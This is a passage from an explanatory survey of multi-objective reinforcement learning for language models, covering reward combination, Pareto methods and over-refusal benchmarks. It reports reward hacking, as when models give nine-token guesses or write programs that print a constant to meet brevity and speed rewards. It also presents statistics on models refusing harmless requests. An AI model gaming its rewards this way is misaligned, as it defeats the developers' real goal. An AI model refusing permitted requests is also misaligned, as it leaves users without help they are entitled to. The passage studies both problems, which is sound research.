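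The minimum rule, which the theorem does not cover, rewards a response only if it is both correct and brief. A brief wrong guess gets no reward, but neither does a correct answer of 300 tokens, so training does not reinforce reasoning until it is short enough to fit the limit. The 1.7B model trained this way gave answers that were both correct and brief 12.5% of the time, compared with 16.4% under Trust-Anchored Gating. Like the 0.9-to-0.1 run, it did not maximise the reward it was trained on.

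With negative answers, the minimum rule can give a reward on only about 5% of problems. The 1.7B model stalled at a pass@4 of 0.387 without collapsing, while the 4B model fell to 0.051.

A strong penalty for moving away from the base model prevented the nine-token answers, but it also prevented learning. The 1.7B model's single-answer accuracy was 0.073 after training, compared with 0.068 before. A penalty a hundred times weaker did not stop the collapse.

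### Programs that exit at once

For coding, Li and colleagues chose problems whose human-written solution takes at least 10 milliseconds on a large input. One reward required a program to pass every test. The other was for speed, with a time limit of either 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs meet, or 3 milliseconds, which no correct program in the test met. The table shows the results for the 1.7B model on 185 test problems.

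| Training reward or method | 60 ms limit: pass@4 | 60 ms limit: running time | 3 ms limit: pass@4 | 3 ms limit: programs that exit in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.176 | 137 ms | 0.176 | 64.1% |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 359 ms | 0.325 | 31.8% |
| Sum | 0.096 | 12 ms | 0.000 | 98.4% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.132 | 11 ms | 0.008 | 97.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.148 | 24 ms | 0.016 | 96.6% |
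| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.355 | 307 ms | 0.335 | 31.0% |

In the examples Li and colleagues print, the model trained on the sum writes a program that outputs a constant without reading its input. With the 3-millisecond limit, this model solved none of the 185 problems. The 4B model still solved some problems, but its pass@4 fell from 0.459 before this training to 0.350 under the looser limit and 0.108 under the stricter one.

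Under the 60-millisecond limit, Pareto dominance again selects models unhelpfully. It rules out the correctness-only model, the second-best in the table, because Trust-Anchored Gating is slightly more accurate and faster. MO-GRPO and Dr. GRPO remain Pareto-optimal because their programs finish sooner, although each solves fewer problems than the untrained model.

### Larger models and looser limits

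The collapse also occurs in Llama models and in a larger Qwen model. Li and colleagues repeated the negative-answer experiment on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Both had a pass@4 above 0.9 after correctness-only training and below 0.1 after training on the sum. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on that sum stayed level with correctness-only training for most of the run, but its single-answer accuracy then fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for correctness-only training.

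Rewards for brevity had less consistent effects. With a limit of 128 tokens, several of the Llama runs fitted their reasoning within the limit and kept an accuracy of 0.55 to 0.62. These runs did not collapse, though their accuracy was well below the 0.766 from correctness-only training. The 30-billion-parameter model, with a limit of 512 tokens, alternated between bare guesses and real solutions and ended at 0.579.

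The 512-token cap on answers probably worsened the results for the two smaller Qwen models. Before training, their answers averaged 479 and 497 tokens, so many must have hit the cap before reaching a result. Correct answers were therefore rare at the start, which is when the brevity reward takes over most easily. The cap also explains why the collapsed 1.7B model dominates the untrained one on single answers. Its nine-token guesses are right 11.9% of the time, while the untrained model's long answers are right only 6.8% of the time.

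Liu and colleagues used a much looser limit of 4,000 tokens and saw no such collapse. Before training, 26.0% of their 7-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, exceeded the limit. Training on the summed rewards with GRPO cut that share to 0.5%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 93.6% to 94.1%. In terms of the two-action model, compatibility was high, so the language model could satisfy both rewards without giving up its reasoning.

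Li and colleagues invented all their extra rewards for the experiments, and few developers would reward negative answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, describes a more ordinary case, in which an AI agent was trained on a weighted sum of five rewards for correctness, grounding in sources, low cost, little redundancy and valid actions. Around step 1,302, the scores for behaviour were still rising while accuracy had begun to fall. This is a single training run, but developers do use these rewards.

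### Trust-Anchored Gating

Li and colleagues' own remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), pays the extra reward only when the response has already earned the most important one, which they call the *anchor*. If A is the anchor reward and B the other, the combined reward is

A × (1 + λB)/(1 + λ),

where λ is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, a response that is correct and brief earns 1, one that is only correct earns 0.5, and one that is only brief earns 0. In the two-action example, the easy action now averages 0.10 and the hard one 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. With more rewards, each adds its own bonus in the same way.

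A brief wrong answer always has the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage is never positive. Unlike the minimum rule, TAG still rewards a long correct answer, so the model keeps reasoning while it learns to give shorter answers. Li and colleagues prove that in the two-action model TAG ends at the hard action from any starting point, as long as correctness is the anchor, compatibility is below 1 and the primary success rate is above zero. The size of λ affects only how fast it gets there.

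Liu and colleagues had already used this gate, giving the length reward only for correct answers. Their total reward was exactly twice the TAG reward with λ = 1, and GRPO's normalisation removes the factor of two. Li and colleagues add the proof and a method for choosing the anchor without being told which reward matters most.

The method has three steps:

1. Train a separate copy of the base model on each reward alone for 300 steps.
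2. Let each copy generate text, and measure how much more probable that text is under the copy than under the base model. The average log-ratio per token is the copy's *drift*.
3. Make the reward with the smallest drift the anchor, discard the copies and start the real training from the base model.

The idea is that a reward open to shortcuts pulls the model into behaviour it would almost never have shown before, such as giving the same number every time. On the 1.7B model, the drift was 3.47 for brevity and 0.29 for correctness. Correctness had the smallest drift in all eight model and task combinations that Li and colleagues tabulate, by a factor of 2.8 to 23.

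Drift has to be measured on text from the trained copy. If training moves 5% of a model's probability to a new behaviour that the base model almost never produces, drift measured on the base model's text is at most about 0.05, however bizarre the behaviour. On the 4B model, measuring drift on the base model's text would have made brevity the anchor, because it drifted less than correctness.

TAG with correctness as the anchor made the 1.7B model's maths answers 33% shorter than correctness-only training did, but lowered pass@4 from 0.481 to 0.453. On the 4B model, answers were 44% shorter and pass@4 fell from 0.634 to 0.581. The smaller model's single-answer accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, compared with 0.310 for correctness-only training. Short wrong answers still made up 39% of its output with λ = 1. In the negative-answer experiment, where the extra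 reward is not useful, TAG matched correctness-only training on both models.

Accuracy fell more on the Llama models, where TAG with the 128-token limit lowered it from 0.766 to 0.657 and 0.627. TAG cannot make correctness and brevity compatible when good answers need to be longer. It also needs a single primary objective. Li and colleagues leave open what to do when several objectives matter equally, as safety and helpfulness might, and their proofs cover only two binary rewards.

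Choosing the anchor by drift is the weakest part of the method. Low drift indicates that a reward is hard to exploit, not that it is important. Suppose a developer rewarded answering in English, and the base model always did so. Every response would earn the reward, so every advantage would be zero and the copy would not drift. This reward would become the anchor, the gate would always be open, and TAG would go back to adding up correctness and brevity. Developers who train a model to solve maths problems already know that correctness comes first, so they can choose the anchor themselves.

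## Training that uses Pareto rank as its signal

Most of the failures in the last two sections began when developers added several rewards into one total. Some newer methods instead use Pareto dominance to decide which responses to reinforce or which models to keep. Dominance alone cannot reject a candidate that is best on one objective and very poor on the others, so the rest of the method determines whether that candidate is reinforced or kept.

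### The case for Pareto signals

One argument is that choosing weights takes a lot of computation. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, note that trying m values for each of n weights means testing mⁿ combinations. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, add that some objectives stop improving early, but fixed weights keep directing training effort to them.

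A total can also hide a requirement that the model never meets. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with FizzBuzz, a programming exercise. The program must return "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Each input from 1 to 60 is a separate test. With the divisors 3 and 11, only the input 33 requires "FizzBuzz", so a program that gets it wrong can still pass 59 of the 60 tests.

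After 153,600 sampled programs, a generator trained with GRPO on the share of tests passed had an average pass rate of 98.07%, but a 0.03% chance of writing a program that handled 33 correctly. With POLPO, the researchers' own method, that chance was 99.28%.

POLPO learns from a pair of programs only when one dominates the other, meaning it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. Suppose three programs score (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) on three tests. The first dominates the third, so training makes the first more likely relative to the third. The second neither dominates nor is dominated by the others, so it has no effect on the update. Training would make the second more likely only if the group also contained a program that failed all three tests, which the second would dominate.

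POLPO reached a 90% chance of producing a fully correct program in all 15 runs, five for each of three pairs of divisors, after about 100,000 samples on average. GRPO trained on the pass rate reached that level in seven runs, even with 512,000 samples. This is good evidence for Pareto signals when one program can pass every test, but weaker evidence for conflicting objectives, such as safety and helpfulness.

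Several researchers also argue that Pareto methods can reach trade-offs that weighted sums miss. Every weighted sum scores at least one of the extremes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), above the earlier balanced solution at (0.45, 0.45). A model that alternates between the extremes averages (0.5, 0.5), which is higher on both objectives, but it never gives a user a single answer that is both correct and short. Pareto rank treats all three answers as equal, so training on it doesn't push the balanced answer below the extremes, but doesn't push it above them either.

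The experiments below don't establish this advantage, because they compare Pareto methods with a few fixed weightings. A Pareto method can beat those without reaching a point that no weighting could select.

### EvoPref: a population of language models

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies NSGA-II, the evolutionary algorithm described earlier, to versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The versions share frozen weights and differ only in their *adapter*, a small set of add-on weights. A reward model scores helpfulness, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, scores harmlessness. The honesty score is the accuracy on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

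The search starts with 32 adapters with small random weights and runs for 50 rounds:

1. Let every adapter answer the same 256 prompts, and score it on the three objectives.
2. Place it in an archive, a grid with ten intervals per objective. An adapter enters if its cell is empty or if it dominates the adapter already there.
3. Choose parents from the population by front and then by crowding distance.
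4. Add random changes to the parents' weights, and in 30% of cases blend them with an adapter from the archive.

The result is the whole archive, which held 187 adapters on average.

Under these rules, an adapter that made the model refuse everything would probably survive. Llama Guard would label almost every refusal safe, so the adapter could have the highest harmlessness score. No other adapter would then dominate it, its crowding distance would be infinite, and it would probably be the only adapter in its archive cell.

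Guo and colleagues did not report such an adapter. The most harmless ones they describe scored above 0.95 on harmlessness and 0.72 on helpfulness, and the most helpful ones scored above 0.85 on helpfulness and 0.76 on harmlessness. This is probably because the search made small changes to a model that was already helpful. A longer search or larger changes might reduce helpfulness further, since the selection rule sets no minimum for it. The helpfulness score of 0.72 is also hard to interpret because it is a rescaled output of a reward model, not the share of requests answered.

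The table shows medians over 30 runs. *Coverage* is the share of the 50 prompt groups on which accuracy exceeds 60%, and *collapse* is the share of prompts whose answers nearly all follow one template. ORPO is an ordinary training method that produces one model, and SMS-EMOA is another evolutionary algorithm.

| Method | Coverage | Collapse | RewardBench accuracy | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
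| ORPO | 70.0% | 20.6% | 75.0% | 89.7% |
| SMS-EMOA | 78.2% | 14.1% | 74.8% | 90.7% |
| EvoPref | 82.5% | 11.0% | 75.5% | 91.2% |
| EvoPref, adapter chosen for safety | – | – | 74.8% | 93.8% |

EvoPref's main benefit is variety, and part of its lead over ORPO may come from having more than a hundred models instead of one. Its most useful component was crowding distance, which had driven NSGA-II away from the front in the earlier experiments. Without it, coverage fell to 70.0%.

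Guo and colleagues picked the adapter in the last row as the most harmless one that kept "acceptable helpfulness". That condition, which a person has to define, excludes the adapter that refuses everything. They also advise developers to inspect the archive before deployment, because the search could find harmful models.

### ParetoPO: ranking the runs of a tool-using agent

ParetoPO applies dominance to single responses. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, train agents that can run Python code or search for documents, and they want correct answers with few tool calls. The efficiency reward is exp(−0.7 × |calls − best|), where "best" is the lowest number of calls in any correct run found so far for that question. A first stage uses hypervolume, which a later part of this section explains. The second stage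 works as follows:

1. Sample eight runs for a question and score each on correctness and efficiency.
2. Sort them into successive fronts, as NSGA-II does.
3. Give the last front a base advantage of 1, the one before it 2, and so on.
4. Within each front, add or subtract up to 0.25 according to a weighted sum of the two rewards, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.
5. Use the results as the advantages in a GRPO update.

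Suppose the agent once solved a question without any tool call, so that "best" is 0, and now produces these four runs:

| Run | Correctness | Efficiency | Front | Advantage | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1 call | 1 | 0.50 | first | 2.25 | 0.80 |
| Correct, 3 calls | 1 | 0.12 | second | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| Wrong, no calls | 0 | 1.00 | first | 1.75 | 0.40 |
| Wrong, 1 call | 0 | 0.50 | second | 0.75 | 0.20 |

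The wrong answer without tool calls is in the first front because no other run is as efficient. Its advantage is above the group's average of 1.50, while the correct run with three calls is below it. The weighted sum would have ranked both correct runs above both wrong ones. The weights in step 4 cannot correct the Pareto ranking because their effect is too small to move a run past one from a better front.

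This happens only when no correct run in the group is at least as efficient as the wrong one. A correct run that matches the "best" number of calls scores (1, 1) and dominates every wrong run. But if all eight runs are wrong, they are ranked by efficiency alone, and training favours the most efficient wrong run. GRPO with only a correctness reward would give no learning signal for that group.

In the experiments, the agents still produced correct answers. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, and a 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

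| Training | MATH500: accuracy | MATH500: calls | Natural Questions: accuracy | Natural Questions: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 77.8% | 2.1 | 40.4% | 1.4 |
| OTC-GRPO | 74.0% | 1.3 | 44.4% | 1.0 |
| MO-GRPO | 71.2% | 2.0 | 41.2% | 1.8 |
| ParetoPO | 80.0% | 0.9 | 48.0% | 0.9 |
| ParetoPO without Pareto ranking | 77.0% | 1.0 | 46.9% | 1.0 |
| ParetoPO, weights 0.2 and 0.8 | 71.5% | 0.6 | 41.3% | 0.6 |

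With its usual weights, ParetoPO dominates every other method in the table. Li, Qian and colleagues suggest that unnecessary tool calls add noise and make runs longer, so removing them can also improve accuracy. If so, the two objectives conflicted less than they seemed to, and efficient correct runs were probably common enough to keep most wrong ones out of the first front. The researchers do not report how often a wrong run ranked first.

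The last row shows that the weights still matter. Favouring efficiency lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 8.5 percentage points and saved 0.3 calls per problem. That model is also non-dominated, since it makes the fewest calls. Li, Qian and colleagues write that Pareto ranking prevents gains on one objective that disproportionately harm the other, but the rule doesn't limit how much the other objective can worsen.

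*POCA* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator to render text. It sorts each group of images twice, once to find those that no other image dominates, which supply positive signals, and once to find those that dominate no other image, which supply negative signals. It ignores the rest. Applied to the five language models from the first section, this method would make A, B, C and D positive and C, D and E negative. The two extreme models, C and D, would be in both sets, and the published algorithm has no step for choosing between the two signals.

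### PG-OT: moving images towards a front

Ba and colleagues' method, PG-OT, also trains image generators, but it leaves non-dominated images alone. Of its four reward models, ICT and HP predict which of two images people prefer with about 88% accuracy. HPS is 73% accurate, and CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, is 60% accurate.

The researchers trace reward hacking partly to these weak rewards and partly to using one target for all prompts. The highest reward that a good image can earn differs from prompt to prompt. If the target is out of reach for a prompt, the model can approach it only by exploiting flaws in the rewards. PG-OT therefore sets separate targets for each prompt:

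1. Before training, generate 50 images for the prompt and keep the non-dominated ones as its front.
2. During training, generate new images and select those that the front dominates.
3. Match the selected images to points on the front by *optimal transport*, which finds the pairing with the lowest total distance between their scores.
4. Adjust the generator to reduce that distance.
5. Every 100 steps, have GPT-4o inspect the images for signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, remove the reward responsible and return to an earlier checkpoint.
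6. Once the remaining rewards are stable, replace the fixed front with new images from the current model. Each image then moves towards those that dominate it.

This rule doesn't correct an image that excels on one reward and fails on the others, because no other image dominates it. If it was among the first 50, it becomes a target. But the images that move towards it score no higher than it does on any reward, so the move doesn't require trading one reward for another. The fixed front comes from the untrained model, so hacked images that appear later can't become targets.

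GPT-4o removed the HPS reward at step 200, after the images became over-saturated and developed vertical stripes. It removed the CLIP reward at step 600, when textures became pixelated. The table shows the share of images that beat the original model's image on both strong rewards, the share that beat it on all four rewards, and the share that lost to it on all four.

| Training | Better on both strong rewards | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
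|---|---|---|---|
| HP only | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum of all four (2:3:2:3) | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| PG-OT, fixed fronts only | 34.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| PG-OT, fixed fronts and GPT-4o | 38.5% | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| PG-OT, complete | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Without GPT-4o's checks, the Pareto targets did worse than the weighted sum in the last two columns. Removing the weak rewards doubled the share of images that improved on all four. Much of PG-OT's success therefore came from removing bad proxies, which cannot be identified by checking for dominance.

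An earlier abstract for the same project, *Strong Reward Only*, states that multi-reward optimisation "does not inherently prevent reward hacking". Human judgements support this, as adding three rewards to HP apparently made the images worse. Ten annotators preferred PG-OT to the weighted sum of all four rewards in 79.6% of comparisons, but preferred it to training on HP alone in only 61.3%.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem. Training on GenEval, which checks for the requested objects, produced simplified scenes with missing backgrounds. Adding HPS as a second reward reduced and delayed the hacking, but the model could still come to rely on shortcuts in long runs. HPS was a useful safeguard here, although it was the first reward to fail in the other project. PG-OT's success with images may not carry over to text, since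 the maths models trained with it in the previous section ended up giving nine-token answers.

In the first two columns of results in the table, an image counts as a success only if it dominates the original, so excelling on one reward is not enough. The training rule instead uses a front, which keeps every image that no other image dominates. When a usable baseline exists, requiring a new model to dominate it excludes degenerate solutions, but it also excludes any model that does worse on one objective for a worthwhile gain on another.

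### Hypervolume and its reference point

With two objectives, each solution defines a rectangle with the solution at one corner and the *reference point* at the opposite corner. The hypervolume of a set of solutions is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. A solution's contribution is the area that only its rectangle covers.

For the five models with reference point (0, 0), the area can be added up in vertical strips, with safety on the horizontal axis:

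- D covers safety from 0 to 0.40, at a height of 0.97, which gives 0.388.
- A extends this to 0.90 at a height of 0.88, adding 0.440.
- B extends it to 0.95 at a height of 0.80, adding 0.040.
- C extends it to 1.00 at a height of 0.02, adding 0.001.

The total is 0.869. C, which refuses almost everything, contributes only 0.001 because its helpfulness is so close to the reference point. E contributes nothing, since A and B dominate it. Unlike dominance, hypervolume depends on the size of the differences between scores.

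The reference point can reverse this result, as the models' contributions show:

| Model | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (0, −1) | Reference (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.051 | 0 |
| D | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0 |

With the reference point at (0, 0), the model that refuses everything contributes almost no hypervolume, while D, the least safe model, contributes almost as much as A. Lowering the reference for helpfulness to −1 makes C the largest contributor, although no model has changed. Raising both references to 0.5 excludes C and D, so the reference point acts as a minimum standard.

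Some researchers consider the neglect of extremes a defect. Emmerich (2026), in *The Magnitude of Dominated Sets*, proposes a measure that gives more credit to the ends of the front. With two objectives and a reference point of (0, 0), it equals 1 + (X + Y)/2 + H/4, where X and Y are the best scores on each objective and H is the hypervolume. Under this measure, C contributes 0.025 and A contributes 0.010. The measure suits a user who wants to see the full range of trade-offs, but not a developer who wants to exclude models like C.

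### Hypervolume as a training signal

Lu and colleagues use hypervolume to decide how strongly to reward a model during training. Their method begins with weights that a person chooses, and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the weighted sum of rewards for each response.
2. Multiply every sum by the current multiplier, which starts at 1, and update the model.
3. Test the updated model on separate problems, and calculate how much hypervolume it adds to the best earlier checkpoints.
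4. Set the next multiplier to 0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(added hypervolume), which lies between 0.5 and 2.

Although the paper calls this weight adaptation, the ratio between the weights never changes. A checkpoint that adds 0.040 to the hypervolume, as A does with reference (0, 0), would give a multiplier of 0.56, and one that adds 0.001, as C does, would give 0.50. The second checkpoint gets almost no bonus, but the next update still follows the same weighted sum. If that sum favours a degenerate solution, hypervolume can slow the training but cannot change its direction.

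Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, with rewards for accuracy, short answers and clear reasoning. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, answer length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the non-dominated checkpoints. RLOO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others.

| Method and weights | Fixed reward | Hypervolume-guided reward |
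|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy first | 0.832 / 701 / 0.962 | 0.850 / 619 / 0.970 |
| GRPO, balanced | 0.832 / 687 / 0.935 | 0.825 / 683 / 0.955 |
| GRPO, efficiency first | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 | 0.840 / 731 / 0.967 |
| RLOO, accuracy first | 0.827 / 677 / 0.965 | 0.829 / 813 / 0.940 |
| RLOO, balanced | 0.820 / 720 / 0.940 | 0.823 / 639 / 0.955 |
| RLOO, efficiency first | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 | 0.843 / 700 / 0.980 |

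The guided version was better on all three objectives in two of the six comparisons and had mixed results in the other four. It needed 2.5 fewer steps to reach its best checkpoints with GRPO but 1.4 more with RLOO, so it was no faster overall.

The GRPO results are hard to attribute to hypervolume. Every response in a step has the same multiplier, so it cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The differences could be chance, or the multiplier could act through another part of the reward, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model. The same objection applies to the first stage of ParetoPO, which uses a smoothed version of this multiplier with GRPO. Replacing it with a fixed reward lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 80.0% to 79.1%, a difference of four or five problems.

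ParetoPO sensibly uses the starting model's scores as its reference point, so a checkpoint less accurate than the starting model adds no hypervolume, however few tools it uses.

Lu and colleagues' second method changes the objectives' weights directly instead of using hypervolume. It raises the weight of an objective when improving it also helps the others, or when it still has a strong effect on the model. In one run, the weight on short answers soon fell from a third to about 0.2, with most of the difference going to accuracy. With GRPO, the method matched the best fixed weighting on accuracy, at 0.836, and cut the average answer from 831 tokens to 650.

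## Models that refuse too much: safety and helpfulness tests

If safety is measured only by the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The test contains no requests that the model should answer, so refusing is always correct.

A model *over-refuses* when it refuses a request it could have answered safely, such as a shop owner's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) warns that optimising models for tests that contain only harmful requests may make them over-refuse. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can over-refuse even when every safety label in their training data is correct, and that researchers still understand little about why.

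Adding a helpfulness score, such as the share of harmless requests answered, exposes a model that refuses everything, because it scores 100% on safety but 0% on helpfulness. The model still stays on the Pareto front, as model C did in the five-model example, unless another model also refuses every harmful request and answers at least one harmless one.

### OR-Bench: harmless requests that look harmful

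Ordinary harmless requests rarely trigger refusals, so a test of over-refusal needs borderline ones. Cui and colleagues generated them automatically:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as privacy and violence.
2. After removing duplicates, the researchers had the same model rewrite each request as five harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal.
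3. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on whether each new request was safe.
4. If they voted against a request, another model without safety training answered it. The request stayed in the benchmark if the three judges found the answer safe.

This produced 80,000 harmless requests. A hard subset contains about 1,000 that at least three leading models refused. A separate set of 600 harmful requests tests whether a model simply answers everything.

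The three judges together approved 16% of the requests that humans had labeled harmful. If one in ten requests was harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of the approved ones would still be harmful. That share is probably higher in the hard subset, because leading models are more likely to refuse harmful requests.

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows some of the results.

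| Model | Harmful requests refused | Hard harmless requests refused | Dominated by another model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 100.0% | 99.8% | no |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.7% | 91.0% | no |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.0% | 43.8% | no |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 96.5% | 12.7% | no |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | 94.7% | 57.4% | yes |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 84.9% | 6.7% | no |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.0% | 3.0% | no |

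Eleven of the 32 models are non-dominated on these two scores, including Claude 2.1, which refused almost every request in both sets. Claude 2.1 scores 3.5 percentage points higher than GPT-4 Turbo on harmful requests but 87.1 points lower on harmless ones, so choosing it would lose about 25 points for every point gained.

Claude 2.1 refused 52.9% of the full set of 80,000 requests, which is still far too many. The difference between the two sets is larger for Claude 3 Opus, which refused 91.0% of the hard subset but only 9.0% of the full set. Its refusals helped determine which requests were hard, so its refusal rate on that subset is inflated. GPT-4 Turbo helped decide which requests were safe, so the results are biased in its favor. Cui and colleagues argue that this kind of bias is small.

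Across the 32 models, the ranking by harmful requests refused closely matched the ranking by harmless requests refused, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). Most of the safer models also refused too many harmless requests. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer requests of both kinds. Between March 2023 and January 2024, the refusal rate fell from 57.4% to 12.7% on hard harmless requests and from 94.7% to 62.1% on harmful ones.

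A system prompt (standing instructions to the model) telling models to be both helpful and safe had a similar effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful requests and about 55 on harmless ones. Mistral Large did better, with increases of about 20 and 10 points. Whether the instruction is a good trade-off can therefore depend on the model.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found no such pattern among 21 open-weight models. The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.03. Part of the difference is probably that Cui and colleagues counted any answer to a harmful request as a failure, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted only answers with unsafe content. Several of the 21 models also had almost no harmful compliance, which leaves little variation to correlate with over-refusal.

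The results include an extreme solution at the permissive end of the front. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless requests, the lowest rate of any model, so no model dominates it. But it gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of harmful requests. Almost any developer would prefer Qwen-2.5-7B, which refused 0.80% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones. A third model, Airavata, refused 40.70% of harmless requests and complied with 11.70% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both measures, so it dominates Airavata.

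### Youden's J and the cost of each error

*Youden's J*, a statistic from medical testing, combines the two refusal rates in one number. It is the refusal rate on requests that a model should refuse, h, minus the refusal rate on benign ones, b:

J = h − b.

| Model | h | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Refuses half of all requests at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
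| Claude 2.1 on OR-Bench | 100% | 99.8% | 0.002 |
| GPT-4 Turbo on OR-Bench | 96.5% | 12.7% | 0.838 |
| Makes no errors | 100% | 0% | 1 |

J gives a model credit only for telling harmful requests from benign ones, so refusing everything and refusing nothing both score zero. This makes it a better measure than a refusal rate. Other summary scores can reward an extreme policy. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of refusals that were justified. On equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, a model that refuses everything has an F1 of 0.67 and a J of 0. A model that refuses half the harmful requests and no benign ones has the same F1 but a J of 0.5.

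J has no explicit weights, but it equals the share of harmful requests refused plus the share of benign requests answered, minus 1, so it ranks models exactly as an equal-weight sum of the two shares would. Using J therefore means treating one percentage point of over-refusal as being as bad as one percentage point of harmful compliance.

Whether that is right depends on how bad each error is and how often it can happen. Suppose a share q of all requests is harmful, answering a harmful request costs M, and refusing a benign one costs R. The average cost per request is

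qM(1 − h) + (1 − q)Rb.

Minimising this loss is the same as maximising J only if qM = (1 − q)R. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, J is appropriate when answering a harmful request is 999 times as bad as refusing a benign one. A higher ratio favours stricter models. With the OR-Bench figures, refusing everything gives a lower loss than using GPT-4 Turbo once the ratio exceeds about 25,000. Such a ratio would be far too high for everyday requests, but a developer might accept it for a few very dangerous topics, where a model that refuses everything is not degenerate.

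### RefusalBench: the same task at three levels of risk

J also depends on which requests a model ought to refuse, and people can disagree about that. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design tasks in May 2026. Its 141 prompts are in 47 groups of three, and within each group the task stays the same and only the protein changes. One prompt is benign, one is borderline and one is dual-use, meaning that the work could serve legitimate research or cause harm. Keeping the task the same makes it less likely that a difference in refusals comes from the type of task.

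The researchers gave every model each prompt five times. Strict refusal rates, which do not count partial answers as refusals, ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

They also wrote 15 control prompts with no legitimate research purpose, which any well-calibrated model should refuse. Seven models refused them in all 75 trials. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once. For these three, a low refusal rate on benign prompts is weak evidence of good calibration, since they hardly refuse anything.

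The table gives J twice, with either the dual-use prompts or the control prompts as the ones to refuse.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Control refused | J, dual-use | J, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
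| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.0% | 3.0% | 45.3% | 0.030 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Grok 4.20 has the highest J under both definitions, although it ranks only seventh by overall refusal rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview moves from eighth to second when the control prompts replace the dual-use ones. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version because it is the harder test. But the dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse all of them. A developer who wants to support such research would trust the control version more.

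Kimi K2.6 and Llama 3.3 70B both have a J near zero on dual-use prompts, one because it refuses nearly everything and the other because it refuses almost nothing. Both failures give a similar J, so the two rates are worth reporting beside it.

On the benign and dual-use prompts, Pareto dominance eliminates Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every dual-use prompt but only a third of the benign ones, so it would dominate even a model that refused everything. Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Opus 4.7, also refused every dual-use prompt but only 33.3% of the benign ones. These rates describe the responses researchers get through each company's service, which may include filters outside the model.

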